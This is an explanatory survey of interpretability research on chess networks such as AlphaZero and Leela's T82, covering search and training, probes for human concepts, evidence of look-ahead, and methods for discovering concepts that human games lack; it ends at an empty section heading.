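# Learned lookahead and new chess concepts in superhuman chess networks

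## How AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero choose a move

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short) are chess programs that play better than any human. They learned by playing against themselves, without human games or human advice about what makes a position good. DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned Go and shogi by the same method, and Leela is an open-source re-creation of it. Each combines a neural network, which takes in a position and rates the possible moves, with a search program that tries out continuations. Any chess knowledge they learned is stored in the network's numerical weights. Researchers have examined the networks to find out what kind of knowledge this is and whether the network itself calculates ahead.

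"Superhuman" describes the engine, which is the whole playing program, including search. The network is only the part that produces its output from a single pass over a position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) attributes superhuman play to AlphaZero's network combined with its search, then studies the network by itself, as most later research has done. Leela's network without search is a strong player but falls clearly short of the best humans.

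### The self-play loop

For any position, the network returns a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the game's result. The engine chooses its move using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an algorithm outside the network that uses both outputs to decide which continuations to explore.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, write out the rule that Leela's search follows. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search stores the policy's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the mean value Q(s,a) of everything it has evaluated below that move. It starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest

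Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves in the position and c is a factor that grows slowly with the visits. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves with a high policy probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. When the search arrives at a position it has not evaluated, it runs the network once. The policy supplies probabilities for the new position's moves. The value (for Leela, the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss) goes back up the path and into every average on the way, with its sign flipped at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule get their exact score without the network.

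A made-up example shows how search can override the policy. Let c be 2, and suppose the search has made 100 visits. An ordinary recapture has a policy probability of 0.50, 80 visits and a mean value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 2 × 0.50 × 10/81, or about 0.22. A queen sacrifice has a policy probability of only 0.05, 4 visits and a mean value of 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.50. The next visit therefore goes to the sacrifice, which will keep getting visits if its mean value stays high. In match play the engine chooses the most visited move, so it may well play the sacrifice despite its low policy probability.

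Training feeds the outcome of the search back into the network. The current network, using search, plays both sides of a game, and the program records the share of visits each move received in every position, along with the game's result. Gradient descent (small repeated corrections to the weights) then moves the policy towards the visit shares and the value towards the result. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, and that search produces better targets. McGrath and colleagues point out that search makes new games slightly better than those already in the training data, which lets the network keep improving after starting from random weights.

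In its training runs, AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations per move. For each side's first fifteen moves, it picked a move at random, weighted by visit counts in the search, and after that it played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the policy's probabilities to vary the games. Training took a million steps of 4,096 positions each, and self-play switched to the latest copy of the network every thousand steps.

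T82, the Leela network used in most of the later studies, learned from the searches of an earlier Leela model rather than its own, according to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The policy still learns to predict how a search will distribute its visits, which is not quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call the visit counts a noisy proxy for the move that gives the best winning chances in searchless play.

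### AlphaZero's convolutional network

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8. One grid has a 1 on each square where the player to move has a knight, another marks the opponent's rooks, and so on. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it, plus details such as castling rights. The board always appears from the point of view of the player to move.

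The main body has 20 blocks, which McGrath and colleagues call layers. Nearly all of them contain two convolutions and add their result to the block's input. A convolution computes new numbers for each square from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore spreads by about two squares per layer, and a bishop on a1 can affect what the network computes at h8 only after three or four layers. Each layer outputs an array of 8 × 8 × 256 numbers, or 256 per square and 16,384 in all. These numbers are called the layer's activations. They change with every position, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

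The last layer feeds two "heads". The policy head scores 73 kinds of move from each square (56 along ranks, files and diagonals, 8 knight jumps, and 9 promotions to a piece other than a queen). The value head estimates the expected result as a single number.

### Leela's T82 transformer

T82 is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), transformers replaced convolutions because they can directly relate any two squares, however far apart, while a convolution relates only nearby ones. The network's full name, T82-768x15x24h, gives its dimensions: 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads per layer. Jenner and colleagues put its size at 109 million parameters, and Sandmann and colleagues at about 95 million.

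A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate set of activations for each. T82 treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so a researcher can meaningfully ask what the network stores at h4 in layer 10. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move is typically stored at the squares involved in it.

Attention carries information from one square to another. Within a head, every square gets a "query" vector and a "key" vector, both computed from its activations. To update square *i*, the head multiplies the query of *i* with the key of every square, which gives 64 scores. Smolgen, a component specific to Leela, adds to each score a term that depends on the whole board. The head then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and square *i* receives information from all the squares in those proportions. If the weight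 from g6 to h4 is close to 1, the head is in effect copying information from h4 to g6. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights, and the 360 heads together have about 1.5 million. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each square separately before the next layer begins.

At the end comes the score for each move. The policy head turns every square's final activations into two vectors, one for the square's role as a starting point (source) and one for its role as a landing point (target). The score of a move is the product of the source vector of the square it leaves and the target vector of the square it reaches:

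score(s → t) = source(s) · target(t)

The network discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Pawn promotions need extra processing. The score of a rook move from d4 to h4 depends only on the final activations at d4 and h4. If a bishop on the far side of the board matters to that move, attention must have moved information about it to one of those two squares at some earlier layer. Researchers can look for that transfer and block it.

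The released version of T82 takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that uses only the current position, so that they could alter positions freely without inventing a matching history each time. They report that this version plays as well as the original. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original.

### Strength without search, and Leela in 2026

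Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points predicts an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. A lead of 100 points predicts about 64%, and 200 points about 76%. The scale defines only rating differences within one pool of players, which matters a lot for networks without search.

Jenner and colleagues report that LazyBot, which plays using only the policy of a Leela network slightly smaller than T82, reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on Lichess, a free chess site. People sometimes quote that figure for T82, but Jenner and colleagues only infer that T82 is probably somewhat stronger. Sandmann and colleagues later put T82 itself on Lichess, where it was rated 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid.

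The supposedly stronger network rated 300 to 500 points lower, but the settings were different. The T82 bot played only other bots, and it drew its first five moves at random from the policy to vary the openings. Miłosz and colleagues give an example of how much the pool of opponents alone can affect a rating. A searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2024 has a rating of 2895 against humans in Lichess blitz and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. They also note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested any of these networks in slow classical games. Calling T82 on its own "master strength" seems fair, but "grandmaster strength" goes beyond the evidence.

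Sandmann and colleagues call the full Leela engine the strongest neural chess engine, citing the 2026 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, say that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest engine of any kind, with Leela often a close runner-up. The label "neural" is a bit imprecise, since Stockfish now also evaluates positions with a small neural network inside a more traditional search. Leela has occasionally beaten Stockfish, including in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, which it won with the networks that Monroe and colleagues describe. It also won two large TCEC Swiss tournaments with those networks.

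T82 was Leela's strongest officially supported network when Jenner and colleagues began their project, but BT3 and BT4 had overtaken it by the time they published. Miłosz and colleagues call Leela's released Chessformer the strongest of the searchless networks that learned by imitation. Monroe and colleagues tested a 191-million-parameter Chessformer in Leela. It made the full engine over 100 Elo points stronger than it was with an older convolutional network, so the result does not give the gain over T82. Playing from its policy alone, this Chessformer was rated 2374, against 2268 for T82 in a separate tournament by Sandmann and colleagues. Both tournaments anchored their ratings to those of Ruoss and colleagues, but the opponents differed, so the gap of roughly 100 points is only weak evidence that the Chessformer's policy is stronger.

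Most of the intervention results on Leela therefore concern a network that is no longer its best. The newer design still treats squares as tokens, still scores moves by their source and target squares, and has a board-dependent attention term that works much like smolgen. The two networks probably have some internal similarities, but that is a guess until someone repeats the experiments on the newer one.

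### Reading a network and intervening on it

One way to study a network is to train a probe, a small separate model, on the network's activations for many thousands of positions. The probe learns to predict a fact about each position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that fact in a form the probe can use.

Everything a probe could predict about a position, such as whether the player has two bishops, is already in the input, so no layer adds new information. McGrath and colleagues suggest thinking of the layers as making that information easier to access, so that a simple probe can find at layer 10 what it could not find in the raw board. They also caution that a probe shows a correlation between a concept and the activations. The network might encode the concept without using it to choose a move.

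To test whether the network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene by changing some activations partway through the computation, letting the rest run as usual, and comparing the output with the normal one. The researcher can set a component to zero (ablation) or replace its value with the one from a run on a slightly altered position (activation patching). If patching the activations at the square h4 in one layer destroys the network's preference for the right move, the network was relying on something stored there. This result alone doesn't show what those activations represented, so Jenner and colleagues also used probes.

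This difference bears on each of the three questions that researchers have asked about these networks. The first is whether the network contains the concepts that human players use, such as king safety or a pinned piece. Because it has never seen a human game, it could in principle have learned to classify positions in a way unfamiliar to people. The second is whether it contains concepts that human theory lacks and, if so, whether a strong player could learn them. The third is whether it looks ahead, in the sense of representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. It could instead rely on a large number of rules of thumb about the current position. A knight fork, for example, can look attractive from its geometry alone, with no calculation of what comes next. Probes can answer much of the first question, but the third needs interventions, because they can test whether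 the network uses the future moves it represents.

### Chess notation

A square's name is a letter for its file, a to h from White's left, followed by a number for its rank, 1 to 8 from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a pawn has no letter. Nf3 means a knight moves to f3. An x marks a capture, + a check and # checkmate. A pawn capture begins with the file the pawn came from, as in hxg6. Three dots after a move number mean the move is Black's.

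Jenner and colleagues use this puzzle as their running example:

1\. Ng6+ hxg6 2. Rh4#

White sacrifices a knight by moving it to g6. Black's only legal reply is to take it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with mate. The line with best play by both sides, like this one, is called the principal variation. In the look-ahead studies, a move is one action by one player (a "ply" or half-move in chess terms), so this line has three moves, where a chess book would count two. The 1st move is Ng6, the 2nd is Black's capture, and the 3rd is Rh4. A move's target square is where the piece lands, which is g6 for the 1st and 2nd moves and h4 for the 3rd.

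## Finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero with probes

McGrath and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero's network represents positions in human terms, even though it was not trained to. If a strong network's representations had nothing in common with human concepts, people would understand little of even a faithful explanation of its decisions. The researchers released the study as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *PNAS* in 2022. One co-author, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

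### Concepts as functions of a position

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in the number of pawns, and some return continuous values.

A concept in this sense captures less than a strong player means by "king safety", but a program can compute it for any number of positions, so nobody has to label them by hand. Many of the functions already existed in Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. It evaluates a position by adding up terms that programmers wrote for material, piece imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues used these terms and Stockfish's total score, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves,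 such as whether the player to move is in check, whether they can capture the opponent's queen, and whether they have a pawn pinned to the king.

### The probe and its controls

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. They sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples so that a probe couldn't score well by always predicting "no". Some concepts are rare, so their training sets were smaller, and the smallest had 50,363 positions.

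They then ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations after each layer. A probe for a numerical concept is a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. Training looks for the weights that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

where c is the concept's true value. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second part penalises large weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse: it has to get by with a limited number of activations. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also passes its sum through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability. The network's own weights stay fixed the whole time.

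The score for a numerical concept is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. The score for a yes-or-no concept is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50% counts as 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

The probe's simplicity matters because a powerful enough probe could compute mobility from the bare board, as Stockfish does, and score perfectly without using anything AlphaZero had computed. A linear probe can't do much computing of its own, so for most concepts it has to rely on the network's computation.

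The bishop pair is an exception because a linear probe can detect it from the raw board. One of the input grids marks the player's own bishops with 1s, so the probe only has to add up that grid and check whether the total is above 1.5. It would go wrong only in the rare games where someone has promoted a pawn to a bishop. A high score deep in the network would therefore be almost no evidence of what AlphaZero has learned.

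Mobility is harder to predict with a linear probe on the raw board, because a piece's effect depends on where the other pieces are. A bishop on c1 can reach seven squares on an empty board, and a pawn of its own on d2 blocks five of them. If the bishop is elsewhere, the same pawn may not block it at all. A linear probe on the raw board has to give "pawn on d2" one fixed weight, whether or not there is a bishop on c1. A probe on the network's activations can capture this interaction only if the network has already combined the two facts into a single activation. Stockfish's mobility score involves interactions like this for every piece on the board, so predicting it better from activations than from the raw board suggests that the network computes some of them.

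McGrath and colleagues made this comparison by probing the raw input, which they call layer zero. They also probed the network at training step zero, when its weights were still random. They needed this second check because even a random network mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, and some of the mixtures may happen to help a probe. As a third check, they trained probes to predict random labels. These scored zero everywhere, so the other probes weren't succeeding just because they had many weights to adjust.

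### What the network learns, when, and where

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every concept and layer at a series of training checkpoints, and plotted the results in what they call what–when–where plots. Each plot shows how well a probe predicts one concept at different depths in the network and points in training. They published the scores only as plots, so the shapes are easier to compare than exact accuracies.

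In most of the plots, the score is low for the raw board and for the untrained network, and it often stays low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. Later in training, it rises quickly from layer to layer and levels off by around layer 10 of 20. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by its middle layers, and that the later layers either select a move or compute something not on their list of concepts.

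One exception is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move, for which the probe's score keeps rising through the whole network. Stockfish's material score, by contrast, becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The probe's predictions of Stockfish's threats term improve during training, then get worse as AlphaZero becomes stronger. The probe can't show whether the network has stopped tracking threats or has developed a better notion of a threat than Stockfish's, though the second explanation seems at least as likely.

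McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total score, in the fully trained network, made its most extreme errors (the top 0.05%). In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

McGrath and colleagues explain this by how the two engines search. Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for an imminent queen capture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange and use the network to evaluate the position, so the network itself has to account for the capture. They take this, together with the result on mate threats, as a sign of some minimal look-ahead. Twelve positions is a small sample, though it would be odd for all of them to involve a threatened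 queen by chance. But a network could learn that an attacked queen makes a position worse without representing the capture as a future move. Later researchers trained probes on future moves directly and combined them with interventions, which gives much better evidence of look-ahead.

### From counting pieces to king safety

Probes run from the network's activations to a human concept. To find out how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues went in the other direction and tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts alone:

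predicted value = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a short list of concept values for the position, and tanh maps the result into the range from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, separately for each checkpoint.

In the first version, the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero starts training without these values, but by 128,000 steps the fitted weights had settled close to them.

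The second version used the six main Stockfish terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable. At the start, none of the weights differed significantly from zero. Material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps, and their weights didn't grow much until 32,000 steps or later. So the network's early evaluations depend mostly on who has more pieces. The confidence intervals for these weights cover three training runs with different random seeds. McGrath and colleagues also published a second full set of what–when–where plots, for a network trained from a different random seed.

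Piece imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, received a small weight at 32,000 training steps but quickly lost it. A probe can still read imbalance from the network's early layers, but not from the last one. Imbalance is thus an example of information that is present in a network but doesn't seem to affect its evaluation much.

The weights still only reflect correlations. If positions with a safe king also tend to have active pieces, the regression has to divide the credit between the two terms, and the network may divide it differently. The network might not use either of Stockfish's formulas, only something correlated with them.

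### AlphaZero's openings and human openings

Like AlphaZero, people learned chess by playing it, over several centuries, and databases record their moves. To investigate whether there is one natural route to mastery, McGrath and colleagues compared the moves AlphaZero's policy preferred at successive training checkpoints with the moves people chose in successive periods.

They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, in bits. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely options. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network's entropy was 4.32 bits, so it treated all 20 as about equally good. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven moves. Human play became more varied over time instead. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy was 0.33 bits because nearly everyone opened with 1. e4. By the end of the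 twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, or between three and four moves.

McGrath and colleagues rightly caution against reading a deep difference between people and machines into this. The human record pools many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes the start of its training, when it had no basis for preferring any move. The training games were also quick and deliberately noisy, which is another reason not to make too much of the fully trained policy's preference for 1. d4.

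For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy hardly distinguishes between openings. Then 1. e4 and 1. d4 rise sharply in probability within about 30,000 steps. Of Black's 20 replies to 1. e4, the four classical ones (c5, c6, e5 and e6) together start with 20% of the probability and reach 80% by step 60,000. After 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favours 2. d4, then switches to 2. Nf3, the standard human choice.

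This burst comes around the time that material and mobility start to affect the value output and probes begin to detect many concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network must learn what pieces are worth before it can recognise a good opening. That is plausible, but a general jump in playing strength would make everything improve at once, even without this dependence.

AlphaZero's opening preferences can also differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5), most experts today consider 3... a6 and 3... Nf6, the Berlin Defence, equally good. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Of four training runs, two gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave 86% and 89% to 3... a6. Each network strongly preferred one of two moves that are probably about equal. Anyone who finds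 an unusual preference in a single network should therefore check a second training run before calling it a discovery about chess.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik studied games between checkpoints from one training run before he had seen the other results. Each pair of checkpoints played 100 games. The 32,000-step checkpoint beat the 16,000-step one in every game. The 64,000-step checkpoint scored 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss against the 32,000-step one, a lead of about 360 Elo points. McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128,000-step checkpoint against the 64,000-step one. These results add up to only 80 games, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

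In Kramnik's view, the 16,000-step version valued pieces crudely and lost games by entering bad exchanges. By 32,000 steps, the program valued material well. The 64,000-step version was mainly better at evaluating king safety in unbalanced positions, where the 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own. The 128,000-step version was even better at predicting which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted sacrifices, defended well, and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in positional play and endgames.

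This fits the regressions well, with material first and king safety later. It is the reading of one expert, who is also a co-author. But he based it on the games rather than the network's activations, so a shared flaw in the probing method couldn't have produced the agreement.

### Representation and use in Hex

The agreement doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts the probes found to choose its moves. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, Pálsson (2024) reports only a moderate correlation between how well a probe detects a concept and how important the concept is to the network.

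One way to make progress is to test whether the program can act on a concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to build a chain between their own two edges. They studied an open-source AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 board. Its main network had eight layers of 512 neurons, far smaller than the chess network.

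Hex players have names for useful local patterns. In a bridge, two stones of the same colour don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues tested seven helpful patterns and two "negative" ones, which mark cells where a player shouldn't move. For example, a dead cell can't affect the result, no matter who fills it.

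For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept. Positive boards contained the pattern plus random enemy stones, and negative boards contained the pattern's stones scattered. As a stricter control than random labels, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on what the network computed for the shuffled boards. These boards contain exactly the same information but lose the adjacency between cells that defines patterns such as the bridge. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, shows how much the network's representation of real Hex structure contributes. The probes detected two patterns involving ladders (a running sequence of attack and defence along an edge) very easily, but selectivity was low, perhaps because these patterns can occur in only a few places.

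The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For a helpful pattern, Lovering and colleagues arranged the board so that the program would win if it made the right reply and lose if it didn't. For a negative pattern, they let the program play on and checked that it never filled the useless cell.

By the end of training, the program could use all seven helpful patterns to win. On the negative patterns, it still made a pointless move in about 25% of the tests. The probes also did worse on these patterns, but the pointless moves don't necessarily mean the program hadn't learned them. AlphaZero's training rewards winning, but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won position doesn't reduce the reward. In one such position, the program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

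The full program, with search, started to pass the tests before the policy alone did and before the probes improved. The search seems to discover first that a bridge works, and the network learns this later by imitating the search. This order is expected from the self-play loop but wasn't guaranteed, since the network might have learned the patterns through its value output first.

The probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when using it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was only a long-term asset. Lovering and colleagues see something similar in the chess plots, where being in check is clearest in later layers and material imbalance in earlier ones. They suggest two explanations but don't test them. Immediate wins may depend on more of the board and so need more layers, or they may bear more directly on the choice of move.

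The study doesn't show that the network uses the representations the probes found when it chooses moves. Lovering and colleagues didn't alter the network's activations or check whether the program misplayed a pattern on the same boards where a probe missed it. They also admit that a single rule, "interrupt the opponent's chain when it is about to win", could describe the right answer in all the tests of helpful patterns. The results make it likely that the network uses something like the human patterns, but not necessarily through the activations that the probes read.

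### Probing on Chess960

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the network and the dataset. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, where certain concepts tend to occur together. For instance, a castled king usually has pawns in front of it, so a probe for king safety may partly detect ordinary castled positions. If so, it would be less accurate in a kind of chess where those patterns are absent.

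Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They used Chess960, a variant with the normal rules but a shuffled back rank, so memorised openings don't help. Their network was the 270-million-parameter version of the searchless transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained at DeepMind. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations, whereas AlphaZero learned from self-play. Lomasov and colleagues report that it plays standard chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at close to amateur level.

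The researchers took standard chess positions for six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from an existing test collection. They also assembled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by experts rated above 2200. They trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. The first, the concept-vector probe, is a sparse direction along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. The second is ordinary logistic regression. Both use only the activations at the token from which the network predicts its move, while the third, a small neural network, uses all 79 tokens.

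Averaged over the six concepts, the accuracies that Lomasov and colleagues report are as follows.

| Probe | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Neural probe | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

Moving to Chess960 lowers the accuracy by 7 to 8 points on average. The individual drops range from about 1.5 points for control of the centre to 11.7 for knight outposts, both with logistic regression, although the abstract gives a drop of 10–20%.

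The evidence is too weak for Lomasov and colleagues' inference that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. The two simpler probes keep most of their accuracy above 50% on the new positions, and some loss is normal when a probe is tested on positions that other people chose and labelled, whatever the network understands. The low scores for Chess960 alone may also reflect a lack of training data, since five-fold cross-validation on 240 positions left each probe only 192 to learn from. The neural probe shows how much a probe's training can matter. It receives all the information that logistic regression does and more, yet it does worse, so its lower accuracy can't mean that the information was missing.

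Lomasov and colleagues' other main result is that probe accuracy falls in the deeper layers, which they describe as "alien". With logistic regression, accuracy is 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 and falls to 50–65% by layer 15. For central pawn play, the accuracy of the concept-vector probe trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960 falls from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15.

In AlphaZero, probe accuracy for most concepts levels off in the later layers and falls only for some, such as material. The two networks differ in design and training, and the studies use different concepts, so the cause of the contrast is unclear. A decline near the output is not very surprising, because the last layers prepare a prediction about a move, which doesn't require a clear representation of the pawn structure.

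The high scores in the early layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lomasov and colleagues report no probes trained on the raw board or on random labels. Several of their concepts are about where the pawns stand, which a linear probe might read almost directly from the input. Without a raw-board baseline, we can't tell whether a score of 80% at layer 2 reflects something the network has worked out or something that was already easy to read from the input. McGrath and colleagues did make the raw-board comparison, and it rules out the second explanation for concepts whose scores start low and rise with depth.

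### What a human vocabulary leaves out

Even a well-controlled probe can detect only a concept the researcher has chosen to test. A probe for king safety, for example, can't reveal that the network has a useful concept for which chess players have no name. This limitation is a practical concern because half of AlphaZero's layers come after layer 10, where the levelling-off begins.

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find concepts without starting from a list. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table of activations into a small number of patterns that approximately add up to the original. Some patterns matched things a chess player would recognise, but most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. These may help select moves, represent concepts that people lack, or be mixtures with no clear meaning.

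Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that even people who study AlphaZero's games by hand see them through human concepts, which limits what they can discover. They instead derived concept vectors from the engine's own search, without starting from a list of human terms.

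## Extracting concepts that human games lack

Training a probe takes labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept that no human has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero's search in place of labels in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). If a concept stored in the network explains why the search chooses one line of play over another, that concept should be more present in the activations along the chosen line than in those along the rejected one. They looked for directions in activation space that fit this pattern, then discarded those that seemed useless or already common in human games.

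The preprint dates from October 2023. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in March 2025 and uses the same basic method.

### Static and dynamic concepts

For McGrath and colleagues, a concept was any function that turns a position into a number. Schut and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means the concept must be useful for some task. For example, someone who learns what a beak is can find the beaks on birds. They test usefulness by teaching the concept to another network. The concept should also contain nothing irrelevant, which is what they mean by "unit", and they try to achieve this by making the concept vector sparse.

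A concept vector v has one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each entry by the matching activation in z and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly a position expresses the concept. This method assumes that the network stores concepts as directions in the layer's activation space. Schut and colleagues accept that they may miss concepts stored in another way.

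Schut and colleagues call a concept static if it is present in a single position, as the bishop pair is. A dynamic concept appears only over a sequence of positions, for example when a player slowly regroups the pieces from one side of the board to the other. They search only for new dynamic concepts, because they want ideas that motivate a plan, and use static concepts to validate the method.

### Preferred and rejected lines

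From the MCTS tree for a starting position, the method takes the line that AlphaZero considers best and an inferior line, meaning one with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. It runs the network on every position in both lines and records a layer's activations. With z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the inferior one, the vector has to satisfy

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t up to the final depth T

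The inequality above applies when AlphaZero chooses a line because it increases something desirable, such as the activity of its pieces. AlphaZero might also choose a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. Reversing it only flips the sign of the vector, so a person interpreting the result has to decide whether AlphaZero is pursuing something or avoiding its opposite. Sometimes the two lines are about equally good and the choice between them is arbitrary, so Schut and colleagues discard pairs with similar values and visit counts.

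One inferior line gives few comparisons, so the method adds others that leave the preferred line later. One departs at the first move, another at the second, and so on until about five moves before the end, which leaves each inferior line some room to develop. Only the positions after a split help determine the vector, because the positions two lines share have identical activations. Schut and colleagues hope the extra lines make it less likely that the vector fits noise or combines several ideas.

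AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the perspective switches after every move. If a concept concerns only the player with the plan, the method compares every second position.

This setup interests people who work on AI alignment. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a use of contrast pairs, which are two inputs whose activations a researcher compares to isolate one difference. The post connects this to researcher Collin Burns's argument that concept discovery without human labels should still work on systems that surpass people.

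### Finding the sparsest vector

Many vectors may satisfy the inequalities. The method picks the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its entries:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to all the inequalities

This penalty pushes most entries to exactly zero, as in McGrath and colleagues' probes. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

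Take a made-up layer with three activations. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, 1) at one step and (2, 1, −1) at the next. Suppose the preferred line has to score higher by at least 1 each time:

2v₁ + v₃ ≥ 1

2v₁ + v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1

The solution is (0.5, 0, 0), with a norm of 0.5. The third activation favours the preferred line at the first step but counts against it at the second, so it does not help. The second activation helps at only one step. Adding the two inequalities gives 4v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2, which no vector with a norm below 0.5 can satisfy. The method keeps the first activation, the only one that separates the lines well at both steps.

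The formulas that Schut and colleagues print omit the required margin of 1 and require only that the preferred line score at least as high as the other. The vector (0, 0, 0) meets that condition, since 0 ≥ 0, and no vector has a smaller norm. Taken literally, the printed method would therefore always return the zero vector. Schut and colleagues don't explain in the preprint's appendix what prevents this, and the same inequality appears in the journal version.

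The actual program must have ruled out the zero vector somehow, because otherwise every position would count as an example of the concept and the novelty score described below would always be zero, which doesn't match the reported results. The usual remedy is to require a margin, whose size doesn't matter much because doubling it only doubles the vector. According to the journal version, the code and the study's games are proprietary, so outsiders reimplementing the method have to guess how the program excluded the zero vector.

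### Too many vectors fit

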